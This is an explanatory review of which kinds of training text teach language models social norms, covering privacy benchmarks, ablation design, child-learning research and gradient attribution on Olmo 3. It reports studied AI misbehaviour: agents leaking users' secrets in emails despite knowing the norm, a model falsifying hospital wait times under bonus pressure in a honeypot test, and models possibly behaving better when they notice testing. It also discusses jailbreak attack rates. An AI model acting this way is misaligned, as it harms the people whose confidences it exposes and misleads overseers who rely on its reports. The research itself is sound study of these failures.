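# Which kinds of training data teach language models social norms

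## What it means for a language model to learn a social norm

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by predicting text. Its developers train it on trillions of words from web pages, books, code and conversations, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. The trained model contains a surprising amount of information about conduct, for example that guests thank their host and that doctors do not discuss one patient with another. Programmers wrote down very few of these rules. The model learned most of them from its training text, where novels, advice columns and forum arguments convey them in quite different ways.

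Developers choose the text a language model is trained on, so it matters which kinds teach social norms. Researchers test this by changing the text and observing how the model changes. Their results are easy to misread, partly because "learning a norm" can mean several things and because a change in the training text usually alters more than the experimenter intended.

### Norms, laws, tastes and habits

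The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* treats norms as rules, kept in force by social pressure, about what a group's members may, must and must not do. The encyclopedia's *Social Norms* (2011) describes an influential account by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in which people prefer to follow a social norm provided that they expect others to follow it and believe others think it ought to be followed.

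Laws differ from social norms because a legislature can rewrite a law, but there is no procedure for amending a norm. A law may forbid a nurse to reveal a diagnosis, whereas a friend who doesn't repeat what you said over dinner is following only a norm.

People's personal opinions can differ greatly from the social norm, so someone who read only those opinions could get the norm wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords guessed that only half of their peers would be.

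Then there is mere regularity. Millions of people brush their teeth each morning, but they would do it whether or not the neighbours did.

That last distinction is hard for a language model because its training rewards it for reproducing regularities of every kind. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) put a newcomer model into a group of models that discussed exam questions. The group enforced an invented rule, such as including a certain symbol in every message, and replied "No response." to a newcomer who broke it. In some runs the members also had quirks that nobody enforced, such as using the made-up word "velmish". The newcomers copied the quirks along with the rule, even when the researchers penalised the copying. Wynn and colleagues chose invented rules so that nothing learned in training could help, whereas this report is about the norms a model learns from its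 training text.

### Knowing a norm, following it, and still following it later

Suppose John is quietly looking for a new job, and his calendar shows a lunch with a recruiter. He asks an AI agent (a model that can use tools such as email) to write to his manager about his week. This task involves three different abilities.

*Norm knowledge* is the ability to say or predict what people approve or disapprove of. A model has it if it says that one should not tell John's manager about his lunch with a recruiter. *Norm-following* means acting in line with the norm when the model has to choose what to do, whether or not anyone has raised the subject. A *robust norm* is one that the model still follows in unfamiliar situations, under pressure and after further training. A model could state the rule, keep John's secret when a colleague asks about it in a chat, and then mention the lunch in an email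 because it was asked to give a full account of the week.

John's case is one of 493 such scenarios that Shao, Li and colleagues built for *PrivacyLens* (2024). They asked each model whether sharing the information would be acceptable. Separately, they gave it the record of an agent's work so far and had it write the final email or message. GPT-4 answered about 98% of the questions correctly but leaked the secret in 26% of its final actions. Claude 3 Sonnet answered 99.8% correctly and leaked in 38%. Adding an instruction to protect privacy barely helped. Claude 3 Sonnet then answered every question correctly but still leaked in 37% of cases.

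Newer models have the same problem. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 12 agents on 936 office tasks and found leaks in 32.5% to 94.4% of them, depending on the agent. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of tasks inside one piece of agent software and 43.6% inside another, so leaking depends partly on the surrounding software. We can infer little about ordinary use from these rates, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. They also didn't ask the agents whether the disclosures were acceptable, so the figures measure the agents' conduct but not their knowledge of the norm.

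Some evidence suggests that language models can know a social norm but fail to recall it at the right moment. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, had three models list the recipient, and the norms suited to that recipient, before writing anything. In runs where the models attempted the task, leaks fell from 51.7% to 16.2% on average without retraining, so the models evidently already had much of the knowledge they needed.

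A norm that a model has learned may not be robust to further training. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) trained finished models a little more on harmless office conversations. In one version the assistant used any personal files that seemed relevant; in the other it answered the same requests but asked permission first. Scores on the PrivacyLens scenarios fell by an average of 70% relative to their starting level after the first version, and by less than 1.5% after the second. Training on empathetic conversations or customer support lowered scores by 17% to 24%. Scores on a test of malicious tasks changed by at most 2%, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the damage. Goel and colleagues scored the PrivacyLens scenarios by whether the model picked the right option, so the extra training may have damaged knowledge as well as conduct.

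Seeing others break a norm can also weaken it. *Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that agents become more likely to disclose sensitive details after seeing other agents do so. This may not always be a failure. On Bicchieri's account, people also follow social norms on condition that others do, and a newcomer who drops a dress code that everyone ignores has understood the situation correctly. John's secret is different because he still expects discretion, however much people in the office gossip.

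### What text enters at each stage

Language models are trained in stages, each using different data. The first and by far the largest is *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge corpus. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for an openly released model family, which was pretrained on as many as 5.9 trillion tokens from sources such as web pages and academic papers. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes another open family, whose developers used machine-generated text for roughly 10 trillion tokens of pretraining data, so any norms in that text had already passed through another model.

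*Midtraining* is a shorter stage that continues the same prediction task on selected, higher-quality text. The term has no settled definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes, but the data is usually code, mathematics and text formatted as instructions, mixed with some of the general corpus. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the number used in pretraining, and was followed by an even more specialised stage for long documents.

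The model at this point is a *base model*, which continues text and has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. The label can mislead, because a recent base model may already have been trained on many assistant conversations. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and written-out reasoning into midtraining, and *K2-Horizon* added records of agents at work in the same stage.

*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. Developers typically begin with example conversations, move on to pairs of answers with the better one marked, and finish with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and a scoring system rewards success. Developers usually add text about refusing harmful requests during post-training, deliberately and in large amounts.

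Pretraining text contains many discussions of secrets but very few examples of an agent choosing what to put in an email. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes pretraining as including almost no agent interactions, and the models' developers leave the shaping of behaviour to post-training. When a model writes such an email, it may rely on its *behavioural prior*, the conduct it falls back on from pretraining when later training has not covered the situation.

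*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared two assistants that different organisations had post-trained from the same Llama 3.1 base weights. Under pressure, Meta's version tended to choose actions that it had itself judged wrong. The other, Tulu 3, showed no such tendency that the test could detect. Since both had the same pretraining, pretraining alone cannot have determined whether the model acts on its judgement. These were small models choosing from fixed menus, but the result is a reason to be cautious about attributing a finished assistant's manners to its pretraining text.

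### What changing the data can show

Researchers' main tool is the *ablation*, an experiment in which they remove or change one part of the training text, keep the rest fixed and measure the difference.

*Filtering* removes chosen text before training and shows what the model fails to learn without it. If the model still learns the norm, it may have learned it from other documents, so the result doesn't rule out that the removed text also teaches it. *Upsampling* raises the share of one kind of text, often by repeating it. This can show that more of the text helps, but not that the model needed it, and in a corpus of fixed size it also reduces the amount of other text. Researchers can also keep the text the same and change its *order*, which tests whether it matters when in training the text appears.

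*Training-data attribution* starts from a model's answer and estimates how much each training document influenced it, without training a second model. This makes it useful for finding documents that may have caused the answer. Goel and colleagues used a related analysis to identify training samples that seemed to weaken privacy, and introspective and emotional exchanges stood out. Their comparison of matched training sets is more convincing because it involved changing the data.

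This invented example shows how an ablation can go wrong. Model A trains on 100 billion tokens, of which 5 billion are advice columns about family, illness and work that often describe people keeping or betraying confidences. Model B trains on the same corpus without the columns. Both models then go through the same post-training, take a quiz on confidentiality, and attempt 200 email tasks like John's. The last three rows are controls that a careful experimenter would add.

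| Invented model | What stands in for the advice columns | Quiz score | Tasks with a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (columns kept) | 91% | 30% |
| B | nothing | 90% | 44% |
| C | random web pages, 5 billion tokens | 90% | 41% |
| D | advice columns on gardening and car repair, 5 billion tokens | 91% | 33% |
| E | articles on family, illness and work, 5 billion tokens | 91% | 40% |

In this invented example, the columns worked mainly by teaching the model how to reply to someone, and their stories of confidences mattered much less. The gap of 14 points between A and B is nearly three times its standard error of about 5, so luck in the choice of tasks is an unlikely explanation. But besides losing those stories, B trained on less text and lost a style in which one person asks for help and another replies with care. Model C restores the size of the corpus and recovers 3 points at most, which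 could be noise. Model D restores the style without any secrets and closes nearly the whole gap. Model E restores the topic and does little. Comparing only A and B can't separate these explanations. If D had scored 43% and E 31%, we would have concluded that topic mattered most, even though the scores of A and B were the same.

The quiz barely moved in any row. An experimenter who measured only norm knowledge would have decided that the advice columns did not matter.

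*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) midtrained a model on documents about a charter of conduct, including worked examples, and the share of conflict cases in which the model followed the charter rose from 22% to 65%. With general discussion of the charter in place of the worked examples, it rose only to 37%. Both versions used 50 million tokens on the same subject, so neither the amount of data nor the topic explains the difference.

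A single run of each model is thin evidence of what its training data taught it. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 150 small models built from 25 pretraining corpora, with several runs per corpus that differed only in their random seed (the number that fixes the starting state and the order of the data). Some models failed to refuse harmful requests more often than others. The choice of corpus accounted for 49% of this variance, the pretraining seed for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%. The intervals around these figures are wide, but roughly half of the variation came from the seeds rather than the choice of corpus.

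Findings from one laboratory may not hold at another either. In *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), adding a data mix that the Olmo 3 team had found helpful for long documents lowered the scores of the report's own model by 2 or 3 points, with everything else held constant.

### How researchers measure it

*Multiple-choice judgements* require a model to choose the right act or judge whether an act is acceptable. They test only knowledge of norms, and can test it badly. In PrivacyLens, for example, the correct answer to every question is "No", so a model that disapproved of everything would get full marks. Researchers can also look for this knowledge inside the model. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021) reported a direction in the internal representations of BERT, an early language model, that tracked people's ratings of actions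 as right or wrong. Nobody had trained BERT on moral judgements. It also had almost no behaviour that could follow or break a norm, so this was norm knowledge alone.

*Toxicity scores* come from an automatic classifier that rates how abusive a model's writing is. They test whether the model follows norms, because the model writes the text itself, but they cover only a narrow family of norms. Schramowski and colleagues note that toxic language is just one way to break a norm. For example, an email that reveals John's job search can break a norm while being courteous.

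*Human preference* tests, in which people compare two answers and choose the better one, also give some evidence about norm-following, but only as far as the rater can see it. The person harmed by a violation is rarely the rater. Shao and colleagues show an email by GPT-4 that revealed a student's grades and still earned the top mark for helpfulness, while one that withheld them scored 1 out of 3. Another language model gave those scores, but a person rating only helpfulness might well agree with them.

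The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests that a model carries out in a test, often after someone has disguised the request to get past its training. It measures how robustly the model follows one norm, refusing to help with harm. The rate depends heavily on which attacks the testers use. Chang and colleagues compared models from separate pretraining runs on the same data and found that the most effective of 91 attack templates on one model was also the most effective on the other in only 27% of comparisons. Refusals can also make a model look better than it is. In tests by Goel and Gurevych, GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8% of scenarios, but it declined to act in 41.9% of them. It leaked in 32.4% of the scenarios it attempted.

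A *honeypot evaluation* stages a situation in which the model could reach its goal by breaking a norm. It tests one part of robustness, whether the model follows the norm under pressure, and repeating it after further training tests more. In one scenario by Reblitz-Richardson, the model plays Dana, a hospital administrator. The average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes, and a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's, depends on reporting less than 30. When asked as an observer, Olmo 3 consistently judged that Dana should report the true figure, but in Dana's role it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts. In a twin scenario without the bonus or the threat to jobs, the false entry was no longer its usual choice. Comparing the two scenarios separates the effect of pressure from carelessness with numbers, but does not account for a model that behaves better because it notices it is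 being tested.

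## Why dialogue, fiction, argument or correction might teach norms

There are at least five ideas about how text teaches norms. A model might learn them from examples of how people behave, or it might need fiction, which shows people's motives and the consequences of their actions. It might need moral argument, which gives reasons. It might have to take part in conversations and be corrected, or it might need examples of norms being broken. Each idea predicts a different failure in a model trained without the relevant text, so experiments can in principle distinguish them. Most of the evidence so far comes from research on people, especially children, and some of it applies poorly to language models.

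### Seeing how people behave

If exposure is enough, models learn norms through ordinary pretraining. A model trained on thousands of emails to managers, almost none of which mention a colleague's job interview, will write emails that leave it out. A model trained without office emails should get office customs wrong, even if it gets wedding customs right.

Philosophers and psychologists have long argued about whether exposure is enough for children to learn moral rules. Nativists such as Susan Dwyer and John Mikhail hold that children end up knowing much more about these rules than anyone has told them, so some of the knowledge must be innate. This argument, known as the *poverty of the moral stimulus*, follows Noam Chomsky's argument about grammar. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) note in *Rational learners and parochial norms* that three-year-olds already have a subtle understanding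 of rules, even though parents rarely teach young children moral rules explicitly and, when they do, usually say "no!" or "don't!".

The philosopher Shaun Nichols, who co-wrote that paper, replies that children can learn a lot from a few examples. Joshua May (2023), in his *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, explains the idea with dice. In his example, a friend picks a die at random from a set with between six and ten sides, rolls it 12 times and never gets more than 5. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls. But any particular sequence of 12 rolls has a probability of (1/6)^12 with the six-sided die and (1/10)^12 with the ten-sided one, so the rolls favour the smaller die by (10/6)^12, or about 460 to 1. This is the *size principle*: when several nested hypotheses fit the evidence, the narrowest is the most probable, and its advantage grows with every example.

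Suppose a child hears adults scold Anna for breaking her promise and Ben for breaking his, but never hears them scold anyone for failing to stop someone else from breaking one. The narrow rule, "don't break your promises", fits what the child hears better than the wide one, "see to it that promises are kept". So the child can learn the difference between doing and allowing without anyone explaining it. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues set out this account in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, and one example of a violation was enough for their participants to infer the narrow rule. Ayars and Nichols (2017) suggest in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that people expect narrow rules because most of the rules they already know are narrow.

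The account is harder to apply to younger children. Partington and colleagues showed 480 adults and 120 children violations of a new rule by members of unfamiliar groups. Adults and seven- and eight-year-olds used the pattern of violations to judge whether the rule applied to one group or to everyone. Five- and six-year-olds mostly applied it to everyone, whatever the pattern, so children may develop this sort of inference too late for it to explain what three-year-olds know. Nativists also object that Nichols's examples are too simple. Moral knowledge includes self-defence, negligence and the duty to rescue, and it is unclear how anyone would learn these by counting violations.

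May suggests that if machines failed to learn moral rules under the conditions in which children learn them, that would count against Nichols. Large language models don't meet those conditions, because they are trained on far more explicit moral instruction than any child hears. The size principle also assumes a fair sample of what the rule covers, and the text they learn from is not a fair sample of conduct. Newspapers report on the nurse who sold patient records, but not on the thousands who didn't. The people in these studies didn't learn from behaviour alone either, since somebody had marked the act as a violation.

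Research on *over-imitation*, the copying of steps that plainly do nothing, comes closer to testing mere exposure. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* describes an experiment in which chimpanzees skipped the useless steps if they could see how the task worked, while children of three and four copied them. Some psychologists think that children believe the extra steps are the proper way of doing things, while others think that children copy all of an adult's deliberate actions and work out later which ones matter. Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, let 89 preschool children see one person do something wrong and another person help. The children then copied the wrongdoer's useless steps as readily as the helper's, and preferred the helper's way only once they knew that the task had another solution. If exposure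 works like this in language models, they will learn bad habits from it as easily as good ones.

### Following characters in fiction

If John leaves his lunch with a recruiter out of an email, the email gives no hint that anything is missing. A novel about John would show why he hides his plans, what his manager does when she finds out, and how John then feels about the colleague who told her. *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction* (Wimmer, Currie and colleagues, 2024) describes a theory by the psychologists Mar and Oatley that fiction simulates social life in a simplified form, which lets readers see social rules more clearly. A model trained without fiction might know that secrets should be kept, but fail to predict what the manager would conclude from the word "recruiter".

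The best-known evidence is a 2013 paper by David Kidd and Emanuele Castano, which Science in the Classroom's *A point to reading* reprints with notes. In the first of five experiments, 86 people read a short piece of literary fiction or nonfiction, then looked at photographs of eyes and chose the word that best described what each person was feeling. The fiction readers did better. In later experiments, readers of literary fiction also did better than readers of popular fiction. Kidd and Castano attributed this to literary fiction's less predictable characters, whose thoughts the reader has to work out.

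The result has not held up well. FORRT's *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind* lists six replication attempts, of which four failed, one succeeded and one had mixed results. *Is reading fiction associated with a higher mind-reading ability?* (Takahashi, Himichi and colleagues, 2023) reports no benefit from reading an excerpt among 304 Japanese students. In a separate group of 338, those who read more fiction scored slightly higher on the photographs once the analysis allowed for an outlier, but people who are good at understanding others may enjoy novels more.

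Wimmer and colleagues pooled 70 experiments and found that reading fiction had an average benefit of 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a typical reader from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The advantage over nonfiction was only 0.10, and they found no reliable effect on moral cognition. Chang (2026), in *Empathy and perspective-taking in literary fiction*, found 0.23 in a smaller set of studies. Longer reading didn't obviously help. Wimmer, Currie and colleagues (2022) had 104 people read an entire book over seven days, and no group's social or moral cognition improved more than another's.

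Most of these readers had spent decades learning about people before they opened the book, so a few pages could add little. A language model has no such experience, and fiction is one of the few kinds of text that regularly report what people think but don't say. The failed replications are therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis for models, though they do remove its most famous support. Fiction can also mislead. Wimmer and colleagues cite experiments in which readers picked up false information from stories even though they knew that authors make things up. A model could likewise learn from thrillers that lying to the police usually succeeds.

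### Reading reasons

The rule "don't mention John's lunch with the recruiter" covers only that lunch, but the reason for it, that the news is John's to tell and could harm him, also applies to the clinic appointment in his calendar. A model that had read rules without reasons would probably do well on familiar cases and badly on new ones. It would probably also struggle when norms conflict, for example when the manager has asked for a full account of the week.

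Children seem to grasp the reasons for rules early. Gasser, Dammert and Murphy (2022), in *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*, summarise more than 100 studies of how children separate moral rules from conventions. Three-year-olds say that hitting is wrong even if the teacher allows it, and explain that it hurts, but they think it is fine to call the teacher by her first name if she agrees. According to *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions*, three-year-olds also enforce moral rules on everybody, but conventions only on members of their own group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* covers a debate about whether this distinction exists at all, and Kelly and Stich (2007) are among the doubters.

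But children might acquire the distinction without hearing any arguments. As May relates it, Nichols's explanation is that they notice where people disagree. An Australian child who learns that July is a winter month may think this is true everywhere until people in films talk about July as summer. People also disagree about marrying a cousin but hardly at all about stealing, so a learner can conclude that the rule about cousins depends on where you live. A corpus full of disagreement would give a language model the same clue. Kleiman-Weiner (2017) describes mathematically how a learner could infer abstract principles from scattered examples of moral behaviour and judgement, by working out how much weight people give to one another's interests. If learning works this way, a model that sees enough verdicts may not need the reasons for them.

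Argument is more useful when norms change. May points out that Americans of many ages and denominations became more accepting of gay people within a few decades, apparently not just because an authority told them to. He suggests that many people loved a child or friend who later came out as gay, saw that their love clashed with their rejection of other gay people, and gave up the rejection. A learner who only tallied what others approved of would have had no reason to be among the first to change.

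### Taking part and being corrected

People can get by with a vague idea of a norm while they only watch others, but when they write an email that breaks it, someone's anger can correct them. If models learn norms from such corrections, a model that has never received any should judge other people's emails correctly but still leak secrets in its own. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed this gap on the PrivacyLens tasks. But both had been through post-training, where models do receive corrections, so a complete lack of correction can't explain the gap.

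Children receive corrections, and they soon correct others too. *The emergence of human prosociality* reports that by the age of three they protest when someone destroys another person's property. It is harder to show that the corrections teach them. *Reading about minds* describes children of seven to nine who got better at recognising feelings, even concealed ones, after eight 90-minute sessions of reading together, but either the stories or the company could have helped. Some social learning needs no interaction. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports that both children and adults copied useless steps without it, and without knowing that they were in an experiment.

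Training a language model on text that contains a correction is very different from correcting the model. During pretraining, the model learns to predict both a rude remark and the rebuke that follows it, and the training penalises bad predictions of either but not the rudeness itself. Rudeness is usually penalised only in post-training, when the model writes its own replies.

### Seeing the norm broken

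According to the contrast hypothesis, a learner has to see a norm broken, ideally along with the reaction, to know that the norm exists and where it stops applying. If every email in the training text kept every secret, discretion would look like a mere regularity, such as starting with "Dear". Some researchers make a related argument that a model which has read some toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly and is easier to steer away from it.

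*Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues, 2023) shows that people's judgments about a new case can depend heavily on whether the examples they have seen are permissions or prohibitions. Eighty adults read about a farm where the mice have only two rules. For half of the adults, the rules allowed mice to visit the red barn and the yellow barn, and for the other half, the rules forbade it. Everyone then rated from 1 to 6 how permissible it was for a mouse called Marky to visit the green barn. The average rating was 1.93 after the permissions and 5.74 after the prohibitions.

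A model trained only on approved conduct might similarly treat anything unfamiliar as forbidden and refuse harmless requests. But this inference makes sense only if the examples were chosen by someone who knew the rules and meant to teach them, which isn't true of text from the web.

The strong claim that nobody can learn a norm without seeing violations seems doubtful. Partington and colleagues compare norms to words, since a child can learn what "dog" means without a list of everything that isn't a dog. But their participants learned the new rule from violations and simply weren't told who was exempt, so the comparison doesn't show that examples of good conduct alone are enough to teach a norm.

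More than one of the five hypotheses can be right, and a single scene can contain the material that all five depend on. When a character in a novel betrays a friend and his sister tells him why that was wrong, the scene includes behaviour, motives, a reason, a correction and a violation, so deleting novels from the training data would remove all five at once.

| Missing text | Failure to expect | What would count against the hypothesis |
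|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour in some setting | The model gets that setting's customs wrong, though its general principles are sound | It works out the customs from general principles |
| Fiction | It states rules correctly but misjudges cases that turn on motives or feelings | Nonfiction about people works as well |
| Moral argument | It handles familiar cases but fails in new ones and when norms conflict | Verdicts without reasons carry over just as far |
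| Taking part and being corrected | It judges well as an observer but breaks the norm in its own role, and doesn't adjust when someone objects | Reading alone closes the gap between judgement and conduct |
| Violations | It overlooks violations, or treats unusual but harmless acts as wrong | Good examples alone teach it the same boundary |

### Raising a model like a child

In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) propose building several of these ingredients into pretraining. They would rewrite the corpus as the experience of a single narrator, an "I" who reads, talks and learns. The text of *Moby Dick*, for example, would follow a statement that the narrator is starting the book today. A biography of a scientist who faked data would come with the narrator's thoughts on how one lie required more. In scripted conversations, the narrator would speak as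 a student, peer or family member. The material would also become harder over time, moving from definitions of honesty to historical cases of corruption and then to dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law.

They argue that an ordinary base model is a mixture of all its authors and can imitate any of them, so users can easily get around the values that developers add in post-training. If the model learned everything through one character with steady values, they expect it would be harder to use the knowledge without the values. Existing assistants would do the rewriting, in a setting where no malicious user could mislead them.

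Aydin and colleagues report no experiment. They concede that comparisons with people shouldn't be relied on too heavily, but add that humans are the only example we have of giving values to a generally intelligent organism. The comparison is weakest for the conversations. In their sample, a grandfather says that people will be kind to you if you are kind to them, and the child answers that this makes sense. The model learns to predict the script, but it never does anything unkind and nobody corrects it, so it is only exposed to someone else's conversation. Scripts like this could include blunders and rebukes, but it is an open question whether a model learns more from them in the first person than in the third.

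The proposal also changes the perspective, the framing as experience, the social scripts, the order and the early commitment to values all at once. If a raised model behaved well, researchers would want to test whether the same text worked just as well in random order, or with "she" in place of "I". Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that the developer has to settle on values before training starts, and that the finished model might adapt badly to other roles.

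### Normative competence

In the examples so far, the training text contained the norm. Wynn and colleagues argue that such text can't be enough, because norms are too numerous, too local and too quick to change. They want models to have *normative competence*, the ability to work out from interaction alone which norms a community enforces. Many of these norms are arbitrary, like dress codes and greetings, so general principles are little help. Communities also tend to enforce them through silence or exclusion, without telling newcomers what they did wrong.

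In the experiment with invented rules, a newcomer that only remembered the last ten debates rarely followed the rule, even when it ran on a Claude Sonnet model. It did much better with a separate component that edited its messages to suit the group, though the results varied widely by rule and by model. One version of the component compared messages that followed the norm with messages the group had rejected. Paying attention to rejections seemed to reduce the copying of members' pointless quirks but by no means stopped it. This is modest support for the hypotheses about correction and contrast.

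Children are more selective, and copy fewer useless steps when copying puts them at a disadvantage. To penalise copying in the models, Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the members habits that used up many words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Copying these habits made the newcomers worse at both following the rule and answering the exam question. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model in the earlier tests, accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half.

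These newcomers had fewer clues than a child usually has, because the rules concerned only wording and format and there were no motives or reasons to guess them from. Each newcomer was also a small model, Gemma 3 4B. Wynn and colleagues did not change the models' training, so their results can't show which text would produce normative competence. One could test that by adding accounts of newcomers learning a group's customs to a training corpus and checking whether the model then learns invented rules faster.

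## Tracing social reasoning back to the training text

Training-data attribution can provide some evidence about these hypotheses, but only for a model whose whole training corpus is public. Olmo 3, from the nonprofit laboratory Ai2, is one of the few such models. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used its 7-billion-parameter version to look for the training text that influenced the model's answers on a test of social common sense.

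### How attribution works

When a model trains on a document, the training procedure calculates how to change each of the model's internal numbers to make the document a little easier to predict. This list of changes is the document's *gradient*. A test question also has a gradient, which is the list of changes that would make the right answer more likely. Training on the document should help the model answer the question if the two gradients point in the same direction, and should hurt if they point in opposite directions.

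Suppose a model had only two internal numbers, and raising the first by 0.8 and the second by 0.6 would make the right answer to the question more likely. Training on document A would raise them by 0.6 and 0.8. We score the document by multiplying the matching changes and adding the results, which gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. Document B would lower the first number by 0.6 and raise the second by 0.8, so it scores −0.48 + 0.48 = 0 and is irrelevant to the question. Document C would lower them by 0.8 and 0.6, so it scores −1, and training on it should make the right answer less likely.

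Olmo 3 has billions of these numbers, so Matlin and colleagues used a method called TrackStar, which compresses each gradient into a much shorter list while roughly preserving how similar any two of them are. It also scales all gradients to the same length, so a document can't get a high score just because its gradient is large. The score estimates the effect of training the finished model on the document once more, which may be quite different from the effect the document had when the model first trained on it.

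Scores for single documents are unreliable because they can depend heavily on the method's approximations and leave out interactions between documents. Matlin and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over groups of documents. Automatic classifiers sorted the corpus's web pages and PDFs by 24 topics and 24 formats, giving 576 groups, such as question-and-answer forums about social life. The researchers scored up to 10,000 documents from each group, about 5.7 million of the corpus's 1.26 billion.

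The groups differ enormously in size, with 44 million pieces of academic writing about science and technology but only 436 pieces of technical documentation about social life. Sampling them equally shows how useful a typical document of each kind is, but not how much each kind contributed to the model in total. A small group with a high score may have contributed very little.

### Which text supported which test

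The researchers chose four multiple-choice tests to separate social subjects from scientific ones and reasoning from factual knowledge. SocialIQA tests social reasoning with questions about people in everyday situations. A question of this type might be what Maria will want to do next after spilling coffee on a colleague's notes. The other three tests were the social science questions from MMLU (a large collection of exam questions), MMLU's science and mathematics questions, and ARC-Challenge, which requires reasoning about science.

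The scores below are in standard deviations, with zero as the average group for that test. A group with a negative score helped less than average but did not necessarily do harm.

| Test | What it measures | Documentation, averaged over topics | Literature crossed with customer support |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | Social reasoning | +0.44 | +16.0 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | Social knowledge | +2.40 | −7.3 |
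| ARC-Challenge | Scientific reasoning | +1.97 | −1.9 |
| MMLU STEM | Scientific knowledge | +2.29 | −5.8 |

Documentation, such as manuals and technical references, was the most helpful format for every test except SocialIQA. Customer support was the most helpful format for SocialIQA, and frequently asked questions and question-and-answer forums were also helpful. Literature and social life were helpful topics for SocialIQA but scored below average for the other three tests.

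HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), an online companion to the revised study, compares the tests across all 576 groups. SocialIQA scores correlated at most 0.21 with those for any other test, while scores for the other three correlated at 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. So the social science exam depended on much the same text as the science exams, and knowledge of facts about society seems to come from different training text than the ability to understand people in social situations.

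Creative writing, including short stories and novel chapters, was close to neutral for SocialIQA. This is evidence against the simplest version of the fiction hypothesis, that models learn social understanding mainly from stories. Text in which people discuss books or their problems scored better. But the scoring cut long documents short, so it may have underrated novels, which can take many pages to show what a betrayal leads to.

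The hypothesis about ordinary behaviour is better supported, though half of the 20 most helpful groups for SocialIQA were not conversational. That half included industrial documentation and legal notices, which were also among the most helpful groups for the science tests, so they may help with something common to all multiple-choice tests.

SocialIQA measures social common sense rather than conduct. At best it tests knowledge of norms, and many of its questions are about feelings or motives that no norm governs. The attribution scores don't show which text would have made Olmo 3 act on its own judgement in Reblitz-Richardson's hospital scenario.

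### The odd group at the top

The most helpful group for SocialIQA was text classified as both literature and customer support, at 16 standard deviations above the average. Such text is hard to picture. In the classification scheme, "customer support" means troubleshooting guides for a general audience, and "literature" includes literary criticism, linguistics and philosophy.

Matlin and colleagues describe the documents as short question-and-answer text of the kind a book club might produce. They average 245 words and use "you" and related words about three times as often as the full corpus. If the description is right, the result makes sense, since people in book clubs discuss why characters did what they did. But the group has only about 34,000 of the 1.1 billion documents that the classifiers sorted, so misclassifying one document in every 30,000 would be enough to fill it. Help pages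 for e-readers, online bookshops and language courses could plausibly end up there too. We can't tell from the frequency of pronouns whether people are discussing a character's motives or asking for help with an account.

This matters because much of the headline result depends on the group. On average, literature scored 1.09 higher for SocialIQA than for the other tests. By a rough calculation from the published scores, this group accounts for about four-fifths of that difference and about two-thirds of the equivalent difference for customer support. The uncertainty interval for literature runs from 0.01 to 2.94, so it barely excludes zero. The result for social life is smaller, at 0.59, but its interval is much narrower, from 0.33 to 0.85. Without the odd group, SocialIQA would still differ from the other tests, but its correlations with them would rise to roughly 0.35.

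The form of these documents may matter more than their subject. The group's score was 17.6 on the SocialIQA questions that the model answered correctly and 4.5 on those it got wrong. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, the group had the largest such gap, although its scores were below average for both right and wrong answers. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace social reasoning* (2026) reports that dialogue-rich text had more influence on both reasoning tests than on the two knowledge tests. Perhaps reading many short question-and-answer exchanges helps a model work through a question on any subject.

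### Making the model forget

A high attribution score predicts that a document matters. Matlin and colleagues tested this with *machine unlearning*, training a finished model further so that it gets worse at predicting chosen documents. Each step combined two changes of equal size, one that made the chosen documents harder to predict and one that preserved the model's predictions of other text. They stopped when the documents were as hard to predict as scrambled versions of them had been at the start.

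For each of the 24 topics, the researchers made one copy of the model forget the 200 documents with the highest scores for a given test. They made another copy forget random documents (1,000, according to HCAI-Lab) from the same topic. They did this three times per topic, which gave 72 comparisons for each test.

If attribution works, forgetting the chosen documents should lower accuracy more than forgetting a larger set of random ones. On SocialIQA it did, by a median of 1.6 percentage points (interval 1.3 to 2.2) from a starting accuracy of about 80%, according to *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), a later account of the same study. The extra loss was 0.2 points on the science questions from MMLU and 0.17 on the social science questions, and both intervals included zero. On ARC-Challenge, forgetting the chosen documents lowered accuracy slightly less than forgetting random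 ones.

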